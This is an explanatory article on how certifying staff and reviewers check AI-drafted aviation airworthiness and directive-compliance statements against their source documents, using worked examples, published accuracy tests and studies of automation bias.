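# How people check AI-generated compliance and airworthiness claims

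## What does an airworthiness or compliance statement claim, and who answers for it?

An assurance claim is a statement that an item meets a stated requirement, or is fit for use, which one party offers for another to rely on. In civil aviation, a mechanic makes one in a logbook after changing a pump, and a manufacturer makes one about a new wing before an authority approves the design. A claim's source documents are the regulations, approved manuals, directives, part certificates or work records that would show whether it is true.

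Until recently, people wrote nearly all airworthiness and compliance statements. AI systems now read maintenance records and regulations and draft statements that an aircraft, part or design meets its requirements. A qualified person still has to accept or reject each statement, and to do that properly they need to know what it claims, which is often narrower than an outsider would expect.

The word "airworthy" covers two claims. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/100* (2026), a national authority issues a certificate of airworthiness when it is satisfied that the aircraft conforms to an approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An inspector can judge much of the aircraft's condition with a torch and a mirror, but needs documents to check that it conforms to the design.

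### A business jet in the hangar

Suppose a privately owned business jet, registered in the European Union, comes in for a heavy inspection with 4,210 flight hours behind it. The jet and its numbers are invented, but the documents and rules are real. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annex I (Part-M)* contains the rules on keeping aircraft airworthy. It makes the owner responsible for airworthiness. The owner of a jet like this one must contract an approved organisation to manage the airworthiness tasks, unless the owner holds that approval. The hangar works under Part-145, the rules for maintenance organisations. For a jet on the American register, the corresponding text would be Part 43, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations.

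The visit starts with a work order, which lists the jobs the owner's side wants done. The instructions for each job come from approved maintenance data, mainly the manufacturer's manuals.

One job comes from an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order from an aviation authority to inspect, repair or modify a type of aircraft or part. Suppose the directive requires a crack inspection of a tail bracket every 600 flight hours and incorporates a manufacturer's service bulletin that recommended every 800. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the incorporated bulletin becomes part of the directive, but the directive may modify it and prevails wherever the two conflict. If the last inspection was at 4,210 hours, the next is therefore due at 4,810, not at 5,010 as the bulletin's interval would suggest.

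Planners break the work into task cards, each with its steps and a space for a signature. The mechanic who inspects the bracket signs the card. EASA (2023), in a policy paper on the roles of maintenance personnel, treats this "sign-off" as a statement that one task or group of tasks has been correctly performed, separate from the release of the aircraft. A trainee cannot sign off a task, so someone authorised to sign off that task must supervise the trainee and sign.

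During the inspection, a hydraulic pump is found to be leaking, and the stores department supplies an overhauled one with an authorised release certificate (EASA Form 1 in Europe, Form 8130-3 in the United States). FAA (2025), an advisory circular on maintenance records from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains what the American form means after maintenance. Whoever signs it states that the work followed Part 43 and takes responsibility for its correctness. The form does not approve the pump for installation on any particular aircraft, so the mechanic has to establish from other documents that it belongs on this jet. The issuer may also send out a corrected form to fix a clerical error without looking at the pump again. That form can look nearly identical to the original, but it is not a statement of the pump's current condition.

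Under the rules, a part is life-limited if its design or manual sets a mandatory replacement limit in hours, cycles or some other measure. The record that follows such a part from aircraft to aircraft must show its part number, serial number and accumulated life. The FAA accepts some estimation for old components with missing histories, but for life limits and directive compliance it requires the actual record since new.

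The log entry comes last. The eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, the current online text of the American rule, requires a description of the work or a reference to acceptable data, the completion date, the name of the person who did the work if someone else approves it, and the approver's signature, certificate number and kind of certificate. The FAA wants the description to be detailed enough for a person unfamiliar with the job to understand what was done and how.

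### What the signed statements assert

The jet cannot leave until someone issues a certificate of release to service. *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, gives the standard wording under the European rules that Britain kept when it left the EU. The signer certifies that the specified work, "except as otherwise specified", followed Part-145, and that "in respect to that work" the aircraft is considered ready for release. The first phrase lets the signer list exceptions, and the second limits the claim to the jobs on the work order. Under the American rule, the signature also approves the aircraft for return to service only for the work performed.

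The CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* allows release only if there are no *known* non-compliances that endanger flight safety. A signer can therefore honestly release an unsafe aircraft if nobody has found the fault. If software compiles the list of open problems, the signer may know only about the problems on that list. When a non-compliance is known, the CAA's *AMC 145.A.50(e) Certification of maintenance* normally rules out release, and says the organisation's procedure should set out how mechanics, supervisors and certifying staff report it.

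A directive compliance status is a different sort of claim because it covers the aircraft's whole life, including work that other hangars did years ago. For each directive, the FAA requires at least the number and revision date, the method of compliance, and, for recurring work, the date of the next action. People already fall short of this minimum. In *Aircraft Return to Service Statements*, an article from the US National Business Aviation Association, the maintenance manager Doug Gordon describes vague entries such as "all ADs complied with" (AD stands for airworthiness directive) as a frequent failing in general aviation. A later reader cannot check that entry because it gives no directive, revision or method to look up.

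"Serviceable" describes parts and equipment that inspection and records show are fit to be used or installed. European law uses the word this way when it requires the owner to ensure that operational and emergency equipment is correctly installed and serviceable, or else clearly identified as unserviceable. A serviceable tag on a stored item is a claim about its condition when it was last inspected.

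Armed forces use the term "serviceable" more. The US military supply system gives each item a condition code, such as A for serviceable and issuable without qualification, F for unserviceable but repairable, or H for condemned. British and Commonwealth air forces also call a whole aircraft serviceable, meaning roughly that no known fault or overdue inspection stops it from flying today. A civil reader should not take "serviceable" in an ex-military record for a civil release. The FAA warns buyers that aircraft from public (government) use may lack the records that civil rules require, and that rebuilding those records can take considerable research.

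In the European airworthiness review, a reviewer periodically examines an aircraft's records and surveys the aircraft. A satisfactory result leads to an airworthiness review certificate, either directly or through a recommendation to the national authority. New rules that have applied since 7 August 2026 are intended to limit recommendations to cases where safety requires the authority's involvement. The reviewer claims that the airworthiness certificate is still valid, based largely on statements that other people signed earlier. If the directive status wrongly gives 5,010 hours for the bracket and nobody checks it against the directive, the review will pass on the error.

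American owners have no such certificate. For privately operated aircraft, the nearest equivalent is the annual inspection, after which the inspector approves or disapproves the aircraft for return to service. An inspector who provides a list of discrepancies is in effect stating that the aircraft is otherwise airworthy. If the list omits a discrepancy, that statement is false, even if everything on the list is true.

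For a new design, the applicant declares to the authority that it has shown compliance with the certification basis, the set of requirements that applies to that type, and supports the declaration with drawings, analyses and test reports. For some systems, and for military aircraft in Britain, the developer also writes an assurance case (or safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim might be that the aircraft can land after losing hydraulic pressure. This is supported by lower claims, such as that the two hydraulic circuits share no component, each backed by a drawing or a test. A checker can compare a compliance statement with a requirement line by line. With an assurance case, the checker must also judge whether the evidence, even if true, is enough to support the conclusion, which is harder to settle by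 looking something up.

### Who may sign, and what the signature costs them

In both systems, who may sign depends on the kind of work. Certifying staff are the people authorised to sign that maintenance was done properly and that the aircraft or part may return to service. The table follows EASA's policy paper for Europe and the January 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations for the United States. "Line" maintenance is lighter work done between flights, and "base" maintenance is heavier work done in a hangar.

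| System | Who | What they may sign |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Authorised person, with or without a licence | Sign-off of tasks that they performed or supervised; no release |
| EASA | Support staff (category B or L licence) | Verification of base maintenance; no release |
| EASA | Category A certifying staff, and task-trained B2 holders | Release of minor scheduled line work and simple repairs, but only their own |
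| EASA | Category B or L certifying staff | Release of line maintenance, and of base maintenance on simpler aircraft, including other people's work |
| EASA | Category C certifying staff | Release after base maintenance |
| FAA | Certificated mechanic, or holder of an inspection authorization | Return to service within the limits of Part 65 |
| FAA | Repair station, or airline or charter certificate holder | Return to service within the limits of its own certificate |
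| FAA | Manufacturer | Return to service of items it rebuilt, altered or inspected |
| FAA | Private pilot | Return to service after preventive maintenance that the pilot did personally |

The business jet needs a category C signature. Under European law, the signer signs on behalf of the organisation but has a personal duty to verify the work. The current text, as quoted by EASA, allows the release to be issued when "that certifying staff has verified" that the ordered maintenance has been properly carried out. The British text now differs, requiring only that "it has been verified", without specifying by whom.

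EASA describes verification as monitoring the work, assisting the people who do it, and checking the result. Checking covers the records, the aircraft's general condition and whether tasks were completed to the required standard. The certifying or support staff decide how intensively to verify. Complex or critical tasks, difficult conditions and tired colleagues call for more verification, while experienced mechanics, familiar jobs and clear instructions allow less. EASA's diagram includes a warning about complacency where verification is lowest, and EASA says the level can never be zero. Verification is "not limited to paperwork" and cannot be done remotely. Software that reads records can therefore help with only the records part of checking.

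Signers don't normally see all the work themselves. On a large job, the category C signer depends on support staff, who watch the work more closely and sign a summary sheet. The rules therefore allow a person to rely on someone else's account, but the support staff hold licences, are authorised by the organisation for that kind of work, and were in the hangar, none of which is true of an AI that writes a summary.

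Others besides the signer are also responsible. Under Part-M, any person or organisation that performs maintenance is responsible for the tasks performed, and the owner must ensure that the aircraft flies only when it is airworthy. In the United States, the owner or operator is ultimately responsible for verifying and validating all record entries. The FAA considers computerised record systems excellent for scheduling but says they usually fall short of the record-keeping rules. The owner or operator must supply whatever is missing, including signatures, and may not delegate that responsibility.

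### What AI tools now produce

Several companies released products for this work in 2026. Bluetail (2026), an Arizona records company, announced a rebuilt platform that reads uploaded documents and files log entries in date order, shows the aircraft's maintenance history on a visual timeline, and answers plain-language questions, such as when the last overhaul took place, with a link to the underlying document. Its Compliance Check compares records with tracking reports and flags missing dates, missing signatures and compliance gaps. Bluetail says this check removes the need to cross-reference the two by hand. According to AIN's *Bluetail AI Platform Tops 30 Million Aircraft Records* (2026), the company counts more than 30 million digitised records on the platform.

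PlaneFacts, from the aircraft broker Aerista, serves buyers and sellers of used aircraft. According to AIN (2026), it deciphers handwriting and technicians' shorthand, shows translations of foreign logs beside the originals, and puts a one-page summary on top. *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform With Microsoft* (Comoglio, 2026) describes a third product, Boeing's Dataliner, as an AI maintenance platform built on Microsoft's tools. General-purpose language models, used without any aviation product, can do related jobs such as listing the requirements in a directive or turning a mechanic's notes into a draft log entry.

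Announcements like these are poor evidence that a product works. Bluetail's release gives no figure for how often Compliance Check misses a gap or reports a false one, and the article on PlaneFacts gives none for misread handwriting. The numbers that do appear tend to measure something else. Bjerregaard, in *MRO's AI Development Efforts Begin Paying Off*, credits Boeing with a 70% productivity gain in some areas from using generative AI on repetitive or text-heavy tasks, but that figure doesn't measure how often the AI makes errors.

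People in this trade already used ready-made wording before AI. In the NBAA article, Joel Felker, who manages a Gulfstream G650, describes keeping a library of pre-drafted statements for inspections and repairs. A person normally fills in the particulars of such a template, whereas an AI draft can already include the part number, revision and hours. People also get these details wrong. Bill Kamm, a director of maintenance, gives the example of aircraft wheels, where the wheel half and the whole assembly have different part numbers. The usual remedy is to have the technical data at hand when signing.

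### How a fluent statement can be false

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It handles text as a sequence of small units called tokens. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After the initial training, developers train the model further to give useful answers, and records software usually includes the relevant documents in the model's input, which makes errors less likely. But no separate step in this procedure compares the finished sentence with the record. "Inspected in accordance with the directive, next due at 5,010 hours" would be equally good English with 4,810 in place of 5,010. Compliance language is highly formulaic, so a model can reproduce its form almost perfectly even when the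 number is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is accepting a wrong statement from the system, as when the tool reports the wrong interval for the bracket, 5,010 hours, and the signer approves the status list. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a life-limited part in the landing gear has a two-year gap in its history, and the tool leaves it off its list of gaps. A signer who works down that list will clear every item and never open the landing gear file. Someone with the directive in hand can quickly catch the wrong interval, but to find the missing history, they would have to search records that the tool did not flag.

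### The signer's three options

The signer can check the draft status list against the source documents by opening the directive and the log entry for the bracket and comparing the revision, the interval and the hours with the draft.

The signer can instead check only the AI's account, by reading its summary and reasons and approving the claim if they are consistent. The bracket claim would pass this check, because the tool correctly added 800 to 4,210 hours and got 5,010. But the tool chose the wrong interval, and only the directive shows that. A link to the underlying document, like the ones Bluetail offers, makes the source quicker to reach, but a signer who doesn't open it has still checked only the AI's account.

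The remaining option is to sign without checking anything. Both this and reading only the AI's account are unverified acceptance, which means approving a claim without comparing it with its source documents. The two can feel very different to the signer, who may have spent ten minutes reading the AI's account carefully. The log entry carries the same signature and certificate number whichever option the signer took.

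## How is an AI-generated compliance claim checked against its source documents?

A line such as "directive complied with, next inspection due at 4,720 hours" looks like one statement, but the facts behind it come from several documents. A reviewer who takes the line as a whole can do little more than judge whether it sounds right. Splitting it up gives the reviewer questions that a document can answer. For a claim about an airworthiness directive, there are five:

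1. Revision: does the cited requirement exist, and is this the revision now in force?
2. Applicability: does it apply to this serial number, with the parts and modifications the aircraft has today?
3. Action: does the claim give the required work and the deadline correctly?
4. Record: does the maintenance record show that someone did that work?
5. Conclusion: does the claim follow from these facts, without going further than they do?

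The list puts in order duties that owners and signers already have and is not an official procedure. The order matters because a reviewer who starts from the wrong revision carries its mistakes into every later check.

### Typical errors and the checks that expose them

Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in the Skies*, repeat an earlier finding that even language models tuned for a technical field invent things, including references to non-existent regulations, in 15% to 25% of their answers to technical questions. They did not test this themselves. They also note that models lack information about directives issued after their training ended, unless the software supplies it.

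A search for an invented directive's number finds nothing, but an outdated directive is harder to spot because it is a genuine document. According to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's online database holds both current and historical directives, going back to 1943. Finding the cited directive there shows only that it once applied, so the reviewer also has to search for anything that replaced it. *Mythbusters*, a blog post from Airworthy, a company in this trade, warns that a superseded directive is no longer in effect and that complying with it does not automatically count as complying with its successor.

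The applicability check needs the directive and a record of what the aircraft has fitted now. According to the FAA's guidance page for owners, *Airworthiness Directives (AD)*, the subject line names the company that holds the type certificate (the approval of the design), and the applicability section lists the affected models and any part numbers or modifications that matter. A directive may also cover only certain serial numbers. Aviation Consumer's *AD Compliance 101* notes that if a directive gives no serial numbers, it covers all of them. Software that searches such a directive for one aircraft's serial number and finds no match could easily report, wrongly, that the directive doesn't apply.

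Under the American rules in *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, a directive still applies to an aircraft it covers after the aircraft has been modified, even if the change was in the area the directive addresses. An AI model might also reasonably but wrongly infer that a directive no longer applies because the owner has already had the affected bracket reinforced. If the change affects the owner's ability to do the required work, the owner must ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of compliance. A draft that marks the directive "not applicable, bracket reinforced" therefore needs either an applicability section that excludes the aircraft or an FAA approval to support it.

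For the action check, the reviewer reads the required work in the directive itself. Under the rule in eCFR's *What actions do airworthiness directives require?*, this can include inspections, conditions and limitations, and any action needed to resolve the unsafe condition. Summaries tend to omit the conditions. Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, tested an assistant that searches drone regulations and writes answers from the passages it finds. When the search returned weak or scattered passages, the answers still read plausibly but often omitted conditions, exceptions or thresholds. Similarly, a draft might say "inspect every 500 hours" when the directive says "every 500 hours or 12 months, whichever occurs first", and an aircraft that flies little would miss its inspection. A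 draft can also add something that isn't in the directive. A directive allows no overrun of its hour limit unless its text provides for one, so a draft that mentions a 10% tolerance needs a sentence in the directive to support it.

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a wrong procedure. The paper's tool finds pages in the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, and passes them to a language model that writes the answer. When asked about removing a radio antenna, the tool found a drawing of the antenna on page 338 but missed the procedure on page 337. The model then made up a procedure from the drawings. Its answer omitted the manual's first step, setting the master switch to OFF, and began with disconnecting the cable. In the manual, the mechanic removes four screws and then pulls the antenna away to disconnect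 it. The answer referred to the drawings, so a reviewer who followed the reference would have found a genuine page showing the right antenna. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to find the page with the instructions and compare each step with the draft.

Maintenance logs are harder to read than directives. Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee (2025) described them as valuable but underused because they are unstructured text, and used language models to summarise and classify 6,169 maintenance records. Such summaries can help people find patterns of failure or locate an entry, but they are a poor basis for the record check because they may drop details it depends on, such as the hours, the signature or which of two engines the mechanic worked on. A model could also label a planned task as finished, or label "inspected, crack noted" as compliance when the directive requires a repair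 before further flight.

The reviewer should open the original entry and check the revision, method, hours and signature, plus the serial number if the work was on a component. An older status list is not a substitute for the entry. If a tool takes "complied with" from last year's list and cites that list as evidence, it is supporting one claim with another. The list may also be out of date, and *The Anatomy of an AD*, a trade article from AviationPros, identifies "current status of applicable ADs" as the key phrase in the American record-keeping rule.

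Even when all the facts are right, the conclusion can be too strong. The record may show an inspection of the left wing fitting, while the draft reports that the aircraft complies with a directive that covers both wings. Or a tool may close a recurring directive after the first inspection. The reviewer can catch these errors by writing out the facts, recalculating the next due time, and taking the aircraft's present hours from the flight log instead of the draft. The word "compliant" is true, at best, on the day it is written, so it is more useful to write "Inspected at 4,120 hours, next due at 4,620", which a later reader can check against the aircraft's current hours.

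### Worked example: an inspection that is 35 hours overdue

In this invented example, a directive requires mechanics to inspect a wing fitting every 500 flight hours. A mechanic last inspected the fitting at 4,120 hours, so the next inspection was due at 4,620. The aircraft now has 4,655 hours, so the inspection is 35 hours overdue.

An AI tool drafts the status list and reports that the aircraft complies, with the next inspection due at 4,720 hours. It cites and links to a genuine revision of the directive, which set the interval at 600 hours. The authority replaced that revision after receiving reports of cracks in other aircraft, when this aircraft had 4,300 hours.

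| Check | Using the revision that the draft cites | Using the current revision |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Genuine document, found under its number | Replaces the cited revision, so the claim fails |
| Applicability | Covers this serial number | Covers this serial number |
| Action | Inspect every 600 hours, as in the draft | Inspect every 500 hours |
| Record | Signed inspection at 4,120 hours | Same entry |
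| Conclusion | 4,120 + 600 = 4,720, so 65 hours remain | 4,120 + 500 = 4,620, so 35 hours overdue |

If the reviewer works from the linked document, the applicability, action, record and conclusion checks all pass. Reading that document more carefully would not help, because the draft reports its contents correctly. The log entry also seems to confirm the draft, because the mechanic worked to the 600-hour revision while it was still in force and the entry cites that same revision. If the new revision had come out before the inspection, the entry would have cited it, and a reviewer comparing the entry with the draft would have noticed the conflict.

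Only the revision check catches the error, and only if the reviewer looks for a later revision as well as confirming that the cited one exists. The reviewer has to search the authority's own database. If the tool's document library contains only the old revision, asking the tool to check its answer will probably produce the same 4,720 hours.

After finding the error, the reviewer has to repeat the other four checks, because a new revision can also change the affected serial numbers or the inspection method. The error matters because, as AOPA points out, an aircraft that doesn't comply with a directive is no longer airworthy, and each flight in that condition is a separate violation. If this aircraft's flights last an hour each, the owner has already committed 35 violations.

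### Checking from the claim, and checking from the requirement

In the example, the reviewer started from a claim in the draft and checked it against the source documents. This direction catches commission errors, which are false statements in the draft. It cannot find a directive that the draft never mentions, because the reviewer has no claim to start from.

To find omissions, the reviewer must start from the full list of applicable requirements and look for a claim that answers each one. For directives, the FAA's guidance page describes building this list by searching for the aircraft, its engines, its propeller and any installed appliance (a separately made piece of equipment). Where a model has several series, the owner searches for both the model and the specific series. Each directive on the list should then have evidence of compliance, a stated reason why it does not apply, or an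 open item that someone still has to resolve. A directive with none of these is an omission.

Suppose the aircraft in the example also has a new propeller from a different manufacturer, and the authority has issued a directive on its blades. The AI's status list covers 41 directives on the airframe and engines. The reviewer traces all 41 lines to their sources and, once the wing fitting is corrected, finds nothing wrong, even though the propeller directive is missing. The reviewer could find it within minutes by searching the authority's database for the propeller, but nothing in the 41 lines would prompt that search.

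The list of requirements has to come from outside the tool's output, because if one search produces both the list and the claims, anything the search missed will be absent from both and the comparison will show no gaps. Even a list from the authority's database depends on knowing what is installed on the aircraft. If nobody recorded a propeller change, the reviewer will look up requirements for the old propeller.

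Operators largely decide for themselves how to organise this. The FAA advisory circular *Airworthiness Directives Management Process* (2011) offers its recommendations as one way to meet the rules and advises operators to consider their size, capabilities, resources and equipment. For one light aircraft, an owner and a mechanic could go through the whole list in both directions. An airline with hundreds of aircraft would need to continuously update its list of requirements, so that each new directive creates an open item before anyone drafts a claim about it.

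Both directions compare documents with other documents. If a mechanic signed for the wing inspection without removing the access panel, the entry at 4,120 hours would look the same and every check would pass. Detecting the omission takes a physical inspection of the aircraft, sometimes by a second person, so EASA's rule that verification cannot be limited to paperwork still matters when software handles the paperwork well.

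### How accurate the tools have been in tests

Published tests cover separate parts of this work. A TU Wien thesis, *LLM-assisted Data Structuring and Analysis for Improving Aircraft Maintenance* (Drop, 2026), measured how well a model extracts applicability information from directives. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of civil aviation maintenance knowledge. The drone assistant and the Cessna manual tool also have published results. The percentages are not directly comparable because the tests used very different definitions of a correct answer, which the table lists.

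| Test | Models | What counted as correct | Result | Were omissions scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, directives | Not named in the abstract | Correct extraction of applicability information | 93.84% with guidance, 54.5% without | Not stated in the abstract |
| Zhang and colleagues, multiple choice | Several, including Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 | The right option | 57% to 69% overall | No |
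| Zhang and colleagues, open questions | Same group | Coverage of a reference answer, as graded by GPT-4o | Scores of 39 to 62 | Yes, partial answers got fewer points |
| Immordino and colleagues, written answers | gpt-oss-20B | Every sentence supported by the retrieved text and citations | 25% to 50%, depending on the wording of the question | Yes, in a separate category |
| Immordino and colleagues, risk categories | gpt-oss-20B | Most common answer in ten runs matches a label set by people | 81.8% | No |
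| Ha and colleagues, finding pages | ColQwen2 | Right manual page among the first five | 93.4% | Yes, as missed pages |
| Ha and colleagues, written answers | GPT-4.1 | Similarity of wording and meaning to a reference answer | 87.2% | Only through lower similarity |

Drop's result is the closest to directive compliance. Giving the model worked examples and a fixed form to fill in, rather than the task alone, raised accuracy from 54.5% to 93.84%. The guided model took about 12.4 seconds per document, which cut the average processing time by more than 90% compared with manual work. People doing the same task scored 57.7%, but they were not experts, so the comparison does not show that the tool is more accurate than certifying staff. The test covered only the directives' applicability statements, not whether a particular aircraft's records match, whether the deadline is right or whether anyone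 did the work.

A tool can score high on each check and still get many claims wrong. Suppose a tool were right 93.84% of the time on each of the five checks, and its errors were independent. About 73% of its claims would then be right on all five. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. A claim with the wrong revision, for example, often has the wrong interval too.

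The CAMB benchmark is more general. Its largest part is 7,969 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as where a particular component is installed. The models answered without the manual in their input, so a low score mostly reflects gaps in what they had memorised. A compliance tool would normally have the documents in its input and might do better. The models tested date from September 2024 to July 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher too.

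The differences between aircraft types may remain after these scores are out of date. The best model overall, a version of Qwen3, answered more than 80% of the questions on the Airbus A320 correctly, but no model reached 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. A firm that tests a tool on airliner questions could therefore overestimate how well it will do on a rarer aircraft.

One CAMB task resembles matching records to requirements. The models had to decide whether a fault description belonged with a given entry in the fault isolation manual, which mechanics use to trace faults. The test set had three mismatched pairs for every true match, so a program that always answered "no match" would score 75%. Eight of the thirteen models scored below that.

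Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to grade answers to open questions. It gave two points if an answer covered the core of the reference answer, one if it covered part of it, and none otherwise. This penalises omissions, but the grading instructions did not mention extra content, so a response with all the right steps and one dangerous invented step could still have received full marks.

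Immordino and colleagues tested their search step with five passages from the drone rules and three versions of a question about each. When the question used the regulation's own terms, the right passage always came first. When the question was substantially reworded, the passage was missing from the first ten results in a quarter of cases. Even with the original terms and perfect search results, only half of the answers had every sentence supported. These percentages deserve caution because each question in a group of five accounts for 20 percentage points, so a result of 75% does not fit the numbers of questions that the paper gives. The paper also records no answers as "incomplete", although its discussion describes answers that omitted conditions and thresholds.

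The same assistant assigned risk and regulatory categories to five sample drone operations. It gave a consistent category for air risk in 96.7% of repeated runs, but the most common answer was right only 80.3% of the time. Getting the same answer from repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

In the Cessna test, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote the 400 questions, and two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics reviewed them. The right page ranked first for 69% of questions and in the top five for 93%. For questions about diagrams, the figures were 47% and 84%. Written answers to a sample of 100 questions scored 87.2% on average, but this score measures how closely an answer resembles the reference text, not whether it is correct. A correct answer about the tightening torque of a fitting, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, scored 86.6%, and an incorrect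 answer of 450 to 550 would probably have scored about the same.

None of these tests gave a tool an aircraft's records and the current directives, then counted its correct compliance claims and the requirements it missed. Related work is at an early stage. The Austrian research funding agency FFG lists a project with TU Wien called AviLex, which will study whether using AI in aircraft maintenance is feasible. A later project with industry partners would trial AI that interprets regulations and helps with inspection documents.

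### Linking each statement to its evidence

Tracing a claim takes much less time if the tool records where each statement came from. Two research groups have proposed ways to do this, one for aircraft certification and one for medical devices. Neither has published results on whether these records help reviewers catch more errors. Whether they do depends partly on how the software displays the evidence.

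Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*, describe a database of aviation regulations they are building at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, mainly for new kinds of aircraft engine. Software splits each regulatory document into entries, each of which is a sentence, a block of text, a figure or a table. Every entry includes a unique identifier, the chapter, the document's name and date, the page number and any references to other documents. Two further fields record whether a person has verified the entry, and that person's name and comments. An AI tool that draws on the database could then cite a specific paragraph and page instead of a 900-page specification.

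Checking every entry by hand would take enormous effort, so the DLR group is trying random spot checks. The first entries come from EASA and two standards bodies, and there are no accuracy figures yet. The group's example entry has a field for the document's date but no field for a later document that replaces it. With only those fields, the 600-hour revision in the worked example would have a correct entry, but the reviewer would still need to search for the document that replaced it.

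For their medical-device proposal, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE reviewed 90 papers on the use of language models in safety engineering. In 38 of them, the main technique was wording the prompt well, and only 15 relied mainly on retrieving outside documents. The group argues that model-generated text should never stand alone, and proposes a "source-linked safety item", which keeps a statement together with everything someone needs to assess it.

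Its example is an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The model generates the statement that a late alarm for a blocked line may leave the patient without enough of the drug. The item links this statement to the requirement for alarm timing, an earlier failure analysis, a test of the alarm's delay and a user complaint. It lists the assumption that staff rely mainly on the alarm, for an expert to review. It also flags weak evidence and possible duplicates, and records the reviewer's decision, the reasons for it and any later changes.

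The same structure would suit the wing inspection. The statement would be "next inspection due at 4,720 hours". The evidence would be the directive with its revision number and date, the aircraft's serial number, and the log entry at 4,120 hours. The assumption would be that the cited revision is still in force. The finished status list doesn't show this assumption, but if it is written out, a reviewer can check it in the authority's database.

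Gangopadhyay and colleagues also propose a measure for each direction of checking. The unsupported-claim rate is the share of generated items that the evidence does not support, which a reviewer finds by checking the claims against the sources. Coverage is the share of items on an expert's own list that the tool also found, which a reviewer finds by starting from that list. They plan to test the system on non-public medical devices or ones they design for the test, so that the model is less likely to have seen similar safety documents in training. They would compare the system with a model that receives only a prompt and with one that retrieves documents.

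Under the proposal, when a requirement changes, the system would find every item linked to it and send them back to an expert for renewed approval. For the wing fitting, this would have happened at 4,300 hours, 320 hours before the inspection was due, if someone had loaded the new revision into the system.

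## How often do people accept AI claims without checking, and what prompts them to?

A link to a source document protects the signer only if the signer opens it. Some researchers have counted how often people look at the sources behind a chatbot's answer, and others have given people wrong AI advice and recorded how many followed it. The participants included paid online volunteers, students, academics, pathologists, radiologists and army cadets. None of them was checking aircraft records, so any conclusion about certifying staff is an inference.

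### How often people look at the sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 paid online participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing in March 2024. They received ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in square brackets that displayed a web address when participants hovered over it. Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never hovered over one.

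Those who did look saw only an address, so probably even fewer read a source. But participants also had little reason to check, since they had picked the questions themselves, may have known some of the answers already, and lost nothing by accepting a wrong one.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge whether each answer was accurate, but did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and mouse movements are an imperfect record of attention. Still, because these students were told to assess accuracy, they are more like reviewers than people who are just asking questions.

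The figure is higher in real conversations, but it covers a looser kind of check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those replies, and carried on without visible objection in the rest.

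This analysis counted "Are you sure?" as a check, although the question only sends the user back to the system that made the claim. The records also don't show clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who looked up the answer without mentioning it would count as accepting the claim. A language model assigned the labels. One person reviewed 400 of its "checking" and "challenging" labels and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how many checks the model missed.

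Conversations also varied widely around the 28.7% average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. Heavy questioning was more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

Academics are a closer comparison with certifying staff, because checking references is part of their job. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers about fabricated references, with 94 valid responses. Of the respondents, 39 admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Only 30 respondents answered as peer reviewers, and 23 of those did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed.

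These are self-reports from people who chose to respond, and "not thoroughly" could mean anything from a quick scan to no check at all. People also tend to overstate their diligence, and Xu and colleagues suspect that happened here, because 86.7% said they verify references while 41.5% admitted the copying.

None of these figures is a false acceptance rate. Many of the unchecked answers were presumably right, and accepting a right answer unchecked does no immediate harm. To study what happens when an answer is wrong, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they usually run experiments.

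### What people do with wrong advice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

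In 38 of the 560 AI-aided assessments (about 7%), a participant who had answered correctly without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. In another 29, a participant corrected a wrong answer by following the AI's correct estimate. Although more answers became wrong than became right, the AI brought participants' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

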